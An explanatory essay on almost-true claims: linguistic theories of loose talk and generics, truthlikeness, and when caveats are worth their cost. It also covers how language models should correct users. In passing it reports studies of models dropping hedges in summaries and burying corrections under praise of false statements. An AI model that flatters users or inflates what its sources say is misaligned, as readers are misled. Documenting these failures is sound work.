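# How language models should handle claims that are almost true but technically false

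## What makes a claim almost true

An almost-true claim is a statement that is false as worded but close to a true one. People make such claims all day long, and so do large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Here are four sentences that a model might write:

- "All mammals give birth to live young." (Platypuses and echidnas lay eggs.)
- "Five hundred people came to the rally." (There were 489.)
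- "A year is a leap year if it is divisible by four." (1900 was not a leap year, and 2100 will not be one.)
- "The enlarged space behind the breastbone is due to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease." (The radiologist had written that the disease might explain it.)

The mammal sentence is a generalization with exceptions, and the rally sentence gives a rounded figure. The leap-year rule fails only in edge cases and gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099. The medical sentence has lost its "may". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a real case in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. A small model, Qwen3 8B, paraphrased a radiology report that offered the lung disease as one of several possible explanations, and the paraphrase left out the hedge, the word or phrase that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim. The patient may well have the disease, but the paraphrase misstates what the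 radiologist concluded, and a clinician who trusted it might begin treatment too early.

A fabricated claim differs from an almost true one because no small correction would make it true. If a model cites a paper that nobody wrote, adding a condition or changing a digit won't fix the citation. Other sentences mislead even though every word is accurate. For example, "patients improved after taking the drug" is misleading if the patients on placebo improved just as much. *Truthfulness and Relevance* (Wilson and Sperber, 2002) quotes a 1975 passage in which the philosopher David Lewis grants that a speaker can spread misinformation without saying anything untrue.

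Honest uncertainty concerns what the speaker knows. If the surviving records disagree about a date, rewording can't settle it, and a writer can only express as much confidence as the evidence supports. Doing this well is called calibration, the match between how confident a speaker sounds and how often the speaker is right. An almost-true claim, by contrast, can usually be fixed by rewording, for example by writing "489" or "most mammals".

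### Loose talk and the pragmatic halo

Suppose someone says that Mary arrived at three o'clock, when she arrived fifteen seconds after three. *Pragmatic Halos* (1999), the article by the linguist Peter Lasersohn that gave the subject much of its vocabulary, argues that the statement is false but close enough to the truth for practical purposes. On this view, an objection would be correct, though unreasonable. The view has to explain what "exactly" adds, because it implies that "at three" and "at exactly three" are true in the same circumstances, yet the two phrases plainly differ in meaning.

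According to Lasersohn, context associates what an expression denotes with a set of things that differ from it only in ways that don't matter in the conversation. He calls this set, ranked by closeness to the denotation, the pragmatic halo. "Three o'clock" denotes an instant *i*. Its halo might include the instants a few seconds before and after, with *x* counting as closer to *i* than *y* if *x* falls between *y* and *i*. Halos combine as meanings do. If one part of a phrase denotes a function *f* with the halo {*f*, *g*, *h*}, and the other part denotes an object *a* with the halo {*a*, *b*, *c*}, then the halo of the whole phrase contains all nine results, from *f*(*a*) to *h*(*c*). Words like "exactly", "all" and "perfectly", which Lasersohn calls slack regulators, reduce how far a speaker may depart from the truth conditions without changing the conditions themselves.

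The width of the halo depends on what people are doing. Lasersohn imagines attackers waiting for a town to fall asleep. They can accept the report that "the townspeople are asleep" if a few insomniacs are awake at home, but not if the same number of lookouts are on guard. In a sleep laboratory where one wakeful subject would ruin the experiment, "the subjects are asleep" allows no exceptions, even without "all". For Lasersohn, a claim must be "close enough not to obscure pragmatically relevant details or distinctions", and the percentage of people awake cannot determine that on its own.

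Round numbers have wider halos than others. A road sign near Zurich airport tells drivers that a stop sign is 103 metres ahead, which visitors find ridiculous, though nobody would find 100 metres odd. Krifka (2007), in *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, explains the difference by what a hearer can infer from the speaker's choice of words. Suppose a speaker who prefers short expressions is reporting a whole number from 1 to 100, with every number equally likely, and says "thirty-eight". If a figure within 10 percent were good enough, thirty-six, thirty-nine or forty would have served as well, and the speaker would have picked "forty" because it is the shortest. The speaker did not, so the hearer takes the number to be exactly 38.

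This argument doesn't apply to "forty", because the speaker's choice of word fits both the exact and the rough reading. The hearer then has to compare how probable each reading is beforehand. The exact reading has a prior probability of 0.01, while the rough one, which covers the numbers from about 36 to 44, has a probability that Krifka puts at 0.08. The rough reading is therefore more likely, unless the setting is something like an arithmetic lesson.

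Brevity only partly explains why some numbers are read as approximate. "Forty-five minutes" is longer than "forty minutes" but still more likely to be read loosely, and the same is true of "eighteen months" compared with "twenty months". Krifka attributes this to landmarks on the scale, such as the quarter hour and the half year. For anyone who writes with a model, this means that surplus digits can mislead readers. Giving a rough estimate as "103 metres" is false precision, meaning more detail than the speaker has grounds for, and readers will take it at face value.

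*TABVER* (Aly and Vlachos, 2024) applies the halo to a program that checks claims against tables. If someone posts on social media that Messi scored a hundred goals and the table has 101, a checker might accept the claim. In a scientific article, where there is no halo, the same table refutes it. A claim of 101 against a record of 100 is less likely to be accepted, because nobody expects 101 to be a rounded figure. Earlier fact-checking work used a fixed percentage margin, which ignores this difference. Language models also ignore it to some extent. Aly and Vlachos found their own system more sensitive to numerical inaccuracy than a language model of the same size.

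### Whether loose talk is false

Lasersohn uses contradictions to argue that loose talk is false. "Although the townspeople are asleep, some of them are awake" sounds contradictory, an observation Lasersohn takes from the linguist Anthony Kroch. "Although more or less all the townspeople are asleep, some of them are awake" sounds fine. If "the townspeople are asleep" already meant that more or less all of them are, the two sentences should sound alike. So it means that all of them are asleep. If two are awake, it is false, but still useful because listeners allow for the exceptions.

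Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, had earlier described the same sort of case without assuming that the claim is false. Every conversation has a standard of precision, which shifts with what people say. "France is hexagonal", an example from J. L. Austin, is true enough under a low standard but not under a high one. If a speaker says "Italy is boot-shaped" and nobody objects, the standard drops and "France is hexagonal" becomes true enough too. If someone denies that Italy is boot-shaped and points out the differences, the standard rises and "France is hexagonal" is no longer true enough.

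Lewis noticed that standards rise more easily than they fall, and that raising them seems commendable even when it gets in the way of the conversation. A pedant can therefore nearly always win by raising them. The philosopher Peter Unger had argued that hardly anything is flat, since for anything you call flat, you can find something flatter. Lewis replied that Unger was changing the standard partway through, and that a pavement someone had called flat was still flat enough for the original conversation.

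Wilson and Sperber reject the assumption behind both accounts, that speakers aim at literal truth and hearers expect it. They think hearers expect relevance, meaning that an utterance should yield conclusions worth the effort of working them out. A student who is told that "the lecture starts at five o'clock" concludes that it is time to leave the library at a quarter to five, and doesn't bother to conclude that the speaker will be talking by 5.01. When Mary suggests a cycling holiday in Holland because "Holland is flat", Peter correctly infers that there will be no mountain roads, and stops before inferring that there are no hills.

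Wilson and Sperber have two good objections to Lewis. The first is that if a standard of precision lets "The lecture starts at five" count as true when the lecture starts at ten past, it should also count as true when the lecture starts at ten to. It doesn't, because people who arrive at five would miss the beginning. A lecture's stated end time works the other way, since the lecture may end ten minutes early but not ten minutes late. The second objection is that some loose talk doesn't involve degrees of precision. A person with a cold who asks for "a Kleenex" will take any tissue, but lowering the standard doesn't turn other brands into Kleenex. Wilson and Sperber also cite experiments in which strangers asked people in public places for the time. People gave it to the minute or rounded it to the nearest five, depending on how useful they thought the exact time would be, and some people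 with digital watches made the extra effort to round.

The lecture example is less of a problem for Lasersohn's account, because a halo is only a set of neighbours and need not be symmetrical. But Lasersohn leaves a general theory of conversation to determine which neighbours belong in the set, and that depends on relevance. A later theory, in *Loose Talk, Scale Presuppositions and QUD* (2019), includes relevance from the start. On this theory, loosening a claim restores its relevance to the question under discussion, and the loose reading need not be weaker than the literal one, although nearly everyone had assumed it must be.

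On balance, Wilson and Sperber better explain why people tolerate a given inaccuracy, but "exactly" and the example of the wakeful townspeople are good reasons to keep a strict literal meaning, at least for times and counts. The theories seldom disagree about whether a sentence is acceptable, but they differ on what has gone wrong when someone objects to it. Suppose a grader, human or automated, rejects a model's answer of "five hundred people" because the count was 489. Lasersohn would say the grader is right that the answer is literally false but unreasonable to fault the speaker for it. Lewis would say the grader has raised the standard of precision. Wilson and Sperber would ask what anyone was going to conclude from the number.

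### Why "ravens are black" survives albino ravens

The sentence "all mammals give birth to live young" is much harder to fault without the "all", which makes it a generic, a generalization with no stated quantity. The stock example of a generic is "ravens are black", which people call true even though albino ravens exist. This tolerance differs from the looseness Lasersohn describes, because the exceptions seem to be compatible with what the sentence means. "Although ravens are black, some of them are albinos" contains no contradiction.

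It is hard to say exactly what a generic generalization means. The examples below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* and Leslie's *Generics Oversimplified* (2015).

| Generic | How many have the property | Do people accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ducks lay eggs | Only the fertile, mature females | Yes |
| Ducks are female | All the females | No |
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | About 1% | Yes |
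| Books are paperbacks | Over 80% | No |
| Humans are right-handed | Over 90% | No |

People accept "ducks lay eggs" but reject "ducks are female," even though only female ducks lay eggs and not all of them do. So no minimum percentage can separate the generalizations people accept from the ones they reject.

Most linguists nonetheless think that generics contain a hidden quantifier, called Gen, which works like an unpronounced adverb such as "usually". "Ravens are black" then has the form Gen *x* [Raven(*x*)] [Black(*x*)], where the first bracket picks out the things under discussion and the second gives the property attributed to them. The best argument for this structure is that it explains ambiguities. "Typhoons arise in this part of the Pacific" can mean that typhoons in general come from there, or that the place is one where typhoons arise, depending on what goes in the first bracket.

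The dissenters point out that "ravens are black" does not answer the question "how many ravens are black?", whereas "most" or "all" would. According to the summary in *MGen* (2025), the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie holds that generics express a primitive, default kind of generalization. David Liebesman holds that they ascribe a property directly to the kind, much as "dinosaurs are extinct" does. *Generics are not quantificational* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues, 2026) adds a new kind of evidence by comparing the probabilities that language models assign to thousands of naturally occurring generics and to quantified sentences. It finds that the models capture many facts about quantifiers, as well as differences between generics and their supposed quantified counterparts, and concludes that generics carry no hidden quantity. The question is still open. A defender of Gen could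 answer that these differences are no surprise, because Gen was never meant to be a synonym of "most" or "usually".

The dispute matters little to a writer, because both sides agree that a white raven disproves "all ravens are black" but not "ravens are black". The writer's risk is in moving from one claim to the other. People have a documented tendency to conflate the two, and Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024) found signs of the same overgeneralization in language models in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*.

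### Truthlikeness, and why Popper could not define it

Philosophers call a statement's closeness to the truth its truthlikeness, or verisimilitude. The solar system has eight planets, so "nine" is false, but it is much closer to the truth than "nine billion". Making a claim vague enough to be true may not bring it closer to the whole truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives the example "the number of planets is either less than or greater than nine", which is true but arguably further from the whole truth than the false answer "nine".

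In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Karl Popper made the first serious attempt to define closeness to the truth. He thought that scientific theories are very probably false but that science still makes progress, which requires some false theories to be closer to the truth than others. Every false theory entails some true sentences, called its truth content, and some false ones, called its falsity content. Popper proposed that theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has more truth content without more falsity content, or less falsity content without less truth content.

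In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another on these terms. If a theory says there are nine planets and we add the truth that the Earth has one moon, the theory also gains a new falsehood, "there are nine planets and the Earth has one moon". Removing an error doesn't help either. If a theory says that there are nine planets and that Mars has five moons, deleting the claim about Mars, which has two, removes a falsehood. But it also removes "if there are nine planets, then Mars has five moons", which is true because, by the rules of logic, a conditional with a false first half is true. Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (1)* (2024) sets out this half of the proof in general form.

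Measuring closeness to the truth by truth content alone also fails, because it puts the theory that there are nine planets, all made of green cheese, closer to the truth than the theory that there are nine planets. Philosophers have since produced many better definitions and are still revising them. Lasersohn, who saw little hope of a general metric, measured closeness one dimension at a time, such as how far off a stated hour is or what share of the townspeople is awake. Anyone who grades model output is better off doing the same, and an instruction to score answers by "closeness to the truth" needs to specify the dimension.

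### Overstating a source

A claim can also be close to its source or far from it, regardless of whether it is true. Scope inflation is widening a claim to more people, places or times than the evidence covers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for it in chatbot summaries. They counted changes such as turning a result about the children in a study into "parental warmth is protective", a general claim in the present tense, or turning "patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder benefit from this therapy" into advice that doctors should recommend it. They say such broad claims are often warranted, but they object to summaries that are broader than the text they summarize.

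Strength inflation is stating a claim with more certainty than the evidence or the source supports. Belem and colleagues contrast "there is evidence to suggest that X may cause Y" with "we conclude that X causes Y". They write *c*(*x*) for the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, and measure the change as δ = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(original), so a positive δ means inflation. They treat inflation as separate from whether the claim is true and whether the model is calibrated, so a rewrite can inflate a correct claim.

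A causal upgrade turns a reported association into a statement of cause. "People who drink coffee live longer" becomes "coffee lengthens life", although healthier people may drink more coffee. A single rewrite can combine this error with others. If a survey of 400 nurses suggests that those on night shifts may have more headaches, summarizing it as "night work causes headaches" extends the finding beyond nurses, drops the "may" and treats a correlation as a cause.

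### Training and grading

Language models learn their habits of wording in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Developers then usually train it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers adjust the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. An automated grader is a program or language model that marks another model's output, often against a reference answer. When there is a reference answer, an almost-true claim is a near-miss, meaning that it is close to the reference but does not match it.

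Belem and colleagues used a language model, gpt-5.4-mini, to compare each original with its rewrite, unlabeled, and rate on a five-point scale which expressed more certainty. They ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted the pair as a tie if the two ratings favored different texts. The model's ratings correlated with the consensus of human annotators at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the average individual annotator. The annotators agreed with one another only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so even human judgments are a rough standard for how certain a sentence sounds.

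## Deciding whether an inaccuracy matters to the reader

A writer who notices an almost-true claim in a draft can leave it alone, reword it, or add a caveat, which is a statement of an exception, condition or limit. The choice depends on who will read the sentence and what they will do with it. This procedure works for a person editing a model's answer and for a model checking its own:

1. Say what the reader will take the sentence to mean.
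2. Look for cases in which that meaning is false.
3. Ask whether this reader could be in one of those cases, or could make a decision that depends on one.
4. If not, keep the sentence. If so, reword it when a word or two will make it true, and add a caveat when the reader needs to know what the exception is.

It saves work to consider what the reader will understand before looking for literal errors. Someone who starts with literal errors will stop at "five hundred people came to the rally", a rounding that misleads hardly anyone. Starting with the reader's understanding also catches mistakes that a literal reading misses. "Mammals bear live young" is true as a generalization despite the platypus, but a reader who takes it to cover every mammal ends up with a false belief.

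"Mammals give birth to live young" is a good answer for a six-year-old who has asked where kittens come from. The only exceptions among more than six thousand mammal species are the five monotremes (the platypus and four species of echidna), and nothing the child does next will depend on them. But a student who writes the same sentence in a biology exam may lose a mark, because examiners ask about the platypus far more often than its numbers would suggest. Whether the inaccuracy matters depends on the share of readers who will need the exception, which can be much larger than the share of mammals that lay eggs.

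A drug dose shows the opposite pattern, where only a few readers need the exception but missing it could seriously harm them. "Adults can take up to 4 grams of acetaminophen (paracetamol) a day" gives the standard limit, which is safe for most healthy adults. Doctors commonly set the limit at about 2 grams for people with cirrhosis, a severe scarring of the liver. A reader with cirrhosis who trusted the sentence could end up in hospital.

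An inaccuracy that is harmless for one use can cause errors in another. "A year is a leap year if it is divisible by four" is enough to work out whether 2028 is one. A programmer writing a date calculator may have to handle birth records from 1900, and so also needs to know that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.

### A rule with numbers

A little arithmetic makes the comparison explicit. Let *p* be the share of readers who would come to harm by acting on the sentence as it stands, *h* the harm to each of them, and *c* the cost to each reader of reading the caveat. With *N* readers, the caveat prevents harm of *N* × *p* × *h* and costs *N* × *c*, so it is worth adding when

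*p* × *h* > *c*

The number of readers cancels out, which means that a large audience is no reason in itself to add a caveat.

Weighing the harm of an inaccuracy against the burden of a caveat requires a common unit, such as seconds of the reader's time. A twenty-word caveat takes about five seconds to read. The other figures below are hypothetical.

| Sentence and reader | Share harmed (*p*) | Harm to each (*h*) | Expected harm per reader | Worth a five-second caveat? |
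|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mammals bear live young", told to a child | 1 in 1,000 | A minute of confusion (60 s) | 0.06 s | No |
| The same sentence, copied into an exam answer | 1 in 10 | A lost mark, worth ten minutes of study (600 s) | 60 s | Yes |
| "Up to 4 grams a day", told to the public | 1 in 5,000 | A week in hospital (604,800 s) | 121 s | Yes |

The figure of 1 in 5,000 comes from assuming that 1 in 50 readers has liver disease and that 1 in 100 of those readers would take enough to be hurt.

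With harm this severe, the caveat is worth including even if only one reader in about 120,000 would end up in hospital. This is a problem for the rule because a common drug has dozens of rare dangers. Each warning would pass the test on its own, but a leaflet with all of them would bury the one about the liver. The rule therefore has to include the attention that a new caveat takes away from the others. Suppose nine more warnings cut the share of readers who notice the liver warning from 80 percent to 50 percent. The nine take 45 seconds to read and reduce the liver warning's protection by about 36 seconds (30 percent of 121), so they are worth including only if together they prevent more than 81 seconds of harm per reader.

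These estimates only have to be accurate enough to give the right decision, so a writer can use them without knowing the true numbers. If the danger to people with liver disease were ten times smaller, the expected harm would still be 12 seconds, compared with the five seconds it takes to read the exception. The danger would have to be more than twenty times smaller to change the decision. In the child's case, the estimate would have to be more than eighty times too low. A writer who thinks that no number of other people's seconds should outweigh a death can also decide to always state an exception whose omission could cause serious injury, which guards against bad guesses too.

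A chatbot often has no information about who is asking. In that case, *p* should describe the people likely to send that particular question. People who ask about painkillers and heavy drinking probably have more liver trouble than the general public. A condition such as "unless you have liver disease" lets readers judge whether the exception applies to them, using facts about their health that the model doesn't have. If the user has already mentioned cirrhosis, the model should give the lower limit as the answer and can leave out the 4-gram figure.

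The rule also counts only the first readers, but people copy what models write. A parent may paste the child's answer into a homework sheet, and a caveat can get lost in the process, as the "may" did when Qwen3 8B paraphrased the radiology report. Small errors can spread through software too. The spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 treated 1900 as a leap year, and Microsoft reproduced the mistake in Excel so that the two programs' dates would match. Excel still has a February 29, 1900, and correcting it now would shift the dates in a huge number of existing files. For text that other people are likely to reuse, a writer should estimate *p* for the wider audience and, where possible, put the qualification in the same sentence as the claim, since a separate sentence is easier to omit.

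### Strict and loose standards

The rule lets some false sentences stand, which not everyone would accept. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognized as such. This standard is easier to apply than a ban on lying because nobody has to work out whether the system meant to deceive. The paper also argues that society can hold AI to a more precise standard than it applies to people, and can raise the standard as systems improve.

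On this view, a model shouldn't write that all mammals give birth to live young if it has the information that platypuses lay eggs, however harmless the error. A good practical argument for this strictness is that readers can't see the model's estimate of harm, and a company that decides which of its own product's falsehoods are harmless has an interest in the result.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin defends the looser view in *True Enough* (2017). Elgin points out that scientists use many statements they know to be false. In the ideal gas model, for example, molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. No real gas is like that, but the difference is negligible for many purposes, and the model makes it easy to see how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Elgin calls such statements "felicitous falsehoods" and thinks they are part of understanding a subject, rather than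 temporary substitutes for the truth. Beginners benefit from them too. A child who thinks that humans descended from apes has the details of the ancestry wrong, but understands more than a child who thinks that humans did not evolve.

Physicists, though, know that the ideal gas is an idealization. Elgin distinguishes accepting a statement, which means being willing to reason and act on it, from believing it. Someone who gets a simplified answer from a chatbot may not know it is simplified, and will then believe it. Elgin's defense therefore applies best to chatbot answers when the reader knows they are simplified, and a phrase like "as a rough picture" is often enough to make that clear.

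The two standards usually agree. Both require the warning about liver disease, and a strict writer can teach the ideal gas without saying anything false, since "physicists treat the molecules as points" is true. They disagree over cases like the child and the mammals. Writing "most mammals" takes about a quarter of a second, while the expected harm of omitting "most" is 0.06 seconds, so the rule narrowly favors leaving the word out. But the harm figure rests on a rough guess, and if that guess was five times too low, the rule would favor adding the word. When a single word makes a sentence true, writers should add it. The strict standard is much less convincing when the truth would take a paragraph that the reader has no use for.

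### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to think and behave, in January 2026. It asks for close to absolute honesty. Claude should not tell even white lies, or create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. It should express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and volunteer relevant information unless other considerations outweigh doing so. The constitution also lists needless caveats as a fault of overcautious models. Under these rules, an almost-true claim made in good faith is not a lie, but leaving liver disease out of the dosage answer would still fail the duty to share relevant information. Explaining echidnas to the six-year-old would probably be a needless caveat.

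OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) as a set of principles and rules of action, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The current edition dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. One of the edition's five core values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is care, which includes doing work that people can rely on.

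The new edition drops most of the detailed guidance on style, and OpenAI now wants style to adapt to what people prefer, presumably including how many disclaimers they want to read. Under the rule above, a user who hates caveats raises *c* but does not change *p* or *h*, so a model should drop the platypus caveat long before the liver warning. OpenAI has kept a stronger default of approaching questions objectively. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but a model should not adopt one just because it guesses they would like it.

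Earlier editions dealt more directly with errors of this kind. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) listed incorrect medication dosages as an execution error, where the model understands the task but carries it out badly. Its suggested remedies included expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. In the February 2025 edition, OpenAI came close to the numerical rule when it asked models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and to take more care as the stakes rise.

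A new subsection on context explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz says the model should use what it knows about a user without overgeneralizing or revealing private information. This could help with the problem of not knowing the reader, for instance when someone asking about painkillers mentioned a liver condition weeks ago. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they offer little help with difficult cases. If that is right, the examples will be least useful for deciding when to add a caveat, because the obvious cases (a lethal dose, a platypus) need no guidance and the rest are matters of degree.

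### When the user makes the claim

Users also make almost-true claims, often as the premise of a question. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August update to the Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Nearly the same procedure works here as for a writer's own sentences. The model has to determine what the user means, where that is false, and whether the error affects anything the user is going to do.

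Suppose a user asks, "Since water boils at 100 degrees Celsius, how long should I boil an egg?" The premise is true at sea-level pressure. If the user is in Lisbon, the model should give a time without correcting the premise. In La Paz, at about 3,600 metres, water boils at about 88 degrees and eggs take longer, so the answer should focus on the correction. If the model doesn't know where the user is, it can briefly note that eggs take longer at high altitude.

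A model should correct an error that could harm the user, even if the user's question doesn't depend on it. For example, a user with cirrhosis who asks for a soup recipe and mentions in passing that 4 grams of acetaminophen a day is fine needs the correction.

Deciding how plainly to correct people is harder, and *Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) suggests that models do it badly. The researchers turned multiple-choice exam questions into false statements, such as "sunspots increase every one hundred years", and put them to seven models in five languages. Some prompts asked whether the statement was true. In others, a supposed student asked for study resources on the topic, or a supposed professor asked for academic papers. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their responses to these requests, and they objected less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend.

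Many of the objections were hard to spot. Across all the models, 29.4% of responses to the students and professors mixed pushback with praise or agreement, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the figure was 60.1%. The agreement tended to come first. Responses averaged 46.7 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained pushback.

The researchers then asked 300 English, German and Chinese speakers to rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's response. Among the English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Even then, fewer than half of the ratings marked the false statement as inaccurate: 46.7% among English speakers, compared with 28.7% after indirect pushback, and 43.8% among German speakers, compared with 28.6%. Among the Chinese speakers, only agreement followed by indirect pushback changed the ratings significantly. The responses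 came from the models' own output, so the types of response may have differed in more than tone. Still, the English and German results are a good reason to put a correction where the user will see it.

The statements in this study were plainly wrong, but some agreement is accurate when a claim is almost true. The researchers classed the phrase "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" as indirect pushback. It would be a fair response to "water boils at 100 degrees" but an evasive one to the sunspot claim, which is off by a factor of about nine. A user who gets the same phrase in both cases can't tell whether the claim has an exception or is simply wrong.

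The best way to correct an almost true claim is to name the case where it fails and explain what follows. If a user planning to boil an egg in La Paz says that water boils at 100°C, the model can reply, "Water boils at about 88 degrees in La Paz, so give the egg a few more minutes." This makes the correction clear without judging the whole claim. Replying "that's false" would overstate the error, and "great point, though there's some nuance" would hide it. If the user's plan depends on the correction, the model should put it in the first sentence.

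Making models more argumentative in general is riskier. When the researchers began the models' responses with "Wait a minute", the models pushed back more often against false statements, but in some cases they also objected more often to true ones. Almost-true claims nearly always contain something to object to, so a model that looks for it will also correct the cook in Lisbon.

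## Narrowing a generalization about history or a group

A writer who decides that a generalization needs repair still has to work out how far it is true. "Spartans began military training at seven" is roughly right about boys from citizen families. It is wrong about girls, and about the helots, the unfree farm workers who far outnumbered the citizens. A better version takes three steps:

1. Make the quantity explicit. Put "all", "most" and "some" in front of the noun, then decide which one the evidence supports and which one the reader is likely to understand.
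2. Look for the strongest counterexample, meaning the one that covers the most people or years, or the one this reader is most likely to run into.
3. Make the smallest change that deals with it.

A generalization can omit several quantities. *A Problem for Generic Generalisations in Scientific Communication* (Bowker, 2022) includes the example "Mice eat cheese", which omits both the share of mice that eat cheese and how often they eat it. Claims about the past often omit dates and places as well. "Medieval peasants ate bread", for example, could cover ten centuries and a whole continent.

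It is worth making the quantity explicit even when the sentence sounds right, because people readily accept generics about rare properties if the properties are distinctive. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, give an equation that Ryu and colleagues fitted in 2022 to people's ratings of sentences like "ducks lay eggs":

*A* = −1.81 + 0.04*P* + 1.16*C* − 0.01(*P* × *C*)

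*A* is how acceptable people find the sentence, from −3 to +3. *P* is how common they think the property is in the group, from 0 to 100. *C* is how likely they think it is that something with the property belongs to this group rather than a similar one, and it also runs from −3 to +3.

Suppose people think that a tenth of some society followed a custom, so *P* is 10. If the custom is distinctive of that society (*C* = 2), the equation gives 0.71, which is mild acceptance. If many other societies had the same custom (*C* = −2), it gives −3.53, which is below the bottom of the scale. When *P* is 90, it gives 2.31 for the distinctive custom and 1.27 for the common one, so distinctiveness matters much less.

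The equation applies only roughly to historical claims, but it suggests why "Vikings raided monasteries" sounds fine although most Scandinavians of the time were farmers. People remember a past society for its unusual customs, and a generic doesn't show how few people followed them. Abassy and colleagues found that the two factors affected twelve language models' judgments much as they affect people's, though less clearly. A model may therefore accept a sentence without accounting for how rare the property is, so it is better to ask it, "What share of them did this?"

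For the second step, it helps to stress one word of the sentence at a time. In "Spartans began military training at seven", stressing "military" draws attention to what the boys learned, while stressing "Spartans" draws attention to the girls and the helots. Allaway and colleagues built a system that automates this kind of search. It uses focus, the emphasis on one part of a sentence, to work out what would count as an exception, and it generated about 370,000 exceptions and confirming examples for about 17,000 generics.

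### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on where the exceptions are.

| Where the exceptions are | Repair | Draft | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| In other places or periods | Limit the place or period | The ancient Greeks chose officials by lottery | Classical Athens chose most of its officials by lottery |
| In one part of the group | Limit the group | Spartans began military training at seven | Boys from Spartan citizen families began state training at about seven |
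| Scattered through the group | Give a supported quantity | The signers of the US Declaration of Independence were born in America | Of the 56 signers of the US Declaration of Independence, 48 were born in America |
| In one conspicuous case | Name the exception | American presidents serve at most two terms | No American president except Franklin Roosevelt has served more than two terms |
| In rival readings of the evidence | Attribute the view | Sparta went to war with Athens out of fear | Thucydides thought that Sparta went to war because it feared the growing power of Athens |

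Writers who have no figures often replace "all" with "most", which is a mistake because "most" means more than half and needs evidence too. If the surviving letters show only that some merchants' wives kept the accounts, the writer can claim only "some". Saying where the evidence comes from is often more useful, as in "several merchants' wives in fifteenth-century Florence kept the accounts".

Attributing a generalization to "some historians" hardly fixes it, because the reader can't tell who they are or how many disagree. Attributing a settled fact is worse, because it suggests a dispute where there is none, as in "According to historians, the Ottomans took Constantinople in 1453."

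### Two historical examples

"Married women in England could not own property before 1870" is close to the truth because of coverture, the common-law doctrine that merged a wife's legal identity with her husband's. When a woman married, her husband took her money, goods and wages. He also controlled her land and kept the rent from it, although he could not sell it permanently without her consent.

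Stressing "property" reveals the strongest counterexample. A family could put property in trust for a wife's "separate use", and courts of equity, which operated alongside the common-law courts, enforced these trusts. Her husband had no control over this separate estate. The arrangement was most useful to families with money, so the rule still holds for most wives, but "could not own property" is false of the women who had a separate estate.

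Stressing "1870" reveals another problem. The Married Women's Property Act of that year let wives keep their wages and some other property, but they gained general rights over their property only under an 1882 Act, which took effect in 1883. A reader who wants to know when the law changed therefore needs the dates of both Acts.

Dropping "married" makes the sentence plainly false, because single women and widows could own property in their own names. Angela Burdett-Coutts, who was single, inherited a banking fortune in 1837 and became one of the richest women in England. A model that shortens the sentence to fit a heading or a bullet point could easily drop the word.

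Adding "western" corrects the claim "The Roman Empire fell in 476." In that year the general Odoacer deposed Romulus Augustulus, the emperor in Italy. The eastern half of the empire, ruled from Constantinople, lasted until 1453, and its people went on calling themselves Romans. A reader who might assume that nothing was left after 476 also needs the 1453 date.

Another, weaker counterexample is Julius Nepos, whom the eastern court recognized as the western emperor and who held out in Dalmatia until his murder in 480. Someone writing a quiz question about the last western emperor needs to know about him, but most other readers don't, because those four extra years don't change their understanding of the period.

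| | Married women's property | The fall of Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Good repair | Before 1870, English common law gave a husband his wife's wages and goods and control of her land, though some families used trusts to keep property out of his reach. | The western Roman Empire fell in 476, but the eastern empire lasted until 1453. |
| Overqualified | Subject to separate estates in equity, pin money, paraphernalia, the custom of London and protection orders under the Matrimonial Causes Act 1857, married women in England generally could not, in many cases, hold certain kinds of property before 1870. | In 476, or 480 if one counts Julius Nepos, what historians conventionally call the western Roman Empire arguably ceased to have an emperor, though the Senate survived and the eastern empire, with an interruption from 1204 to 1261, lasted until 1453. |
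| Empty | Women's property rights in English history were complex. | The fall of Rome was a complex process. |

The overqualified versions are hard to fault on accuracy, but the one about married women lists the exceptions without stating the rule. A student who reads it will not learn who owned a wife's wages, which is the most important thing to know about the subject.

The empty versions avoid error by dropping the original claim. They say only that the subject was complex, which is also true of men's property rights and the fall of every other empire. One way to catch an empty repair is to ask what discovery could prove it wrong. New documents could show that husbands did not control their wives' land, but it is hard to imagine any that would show the law was simple.

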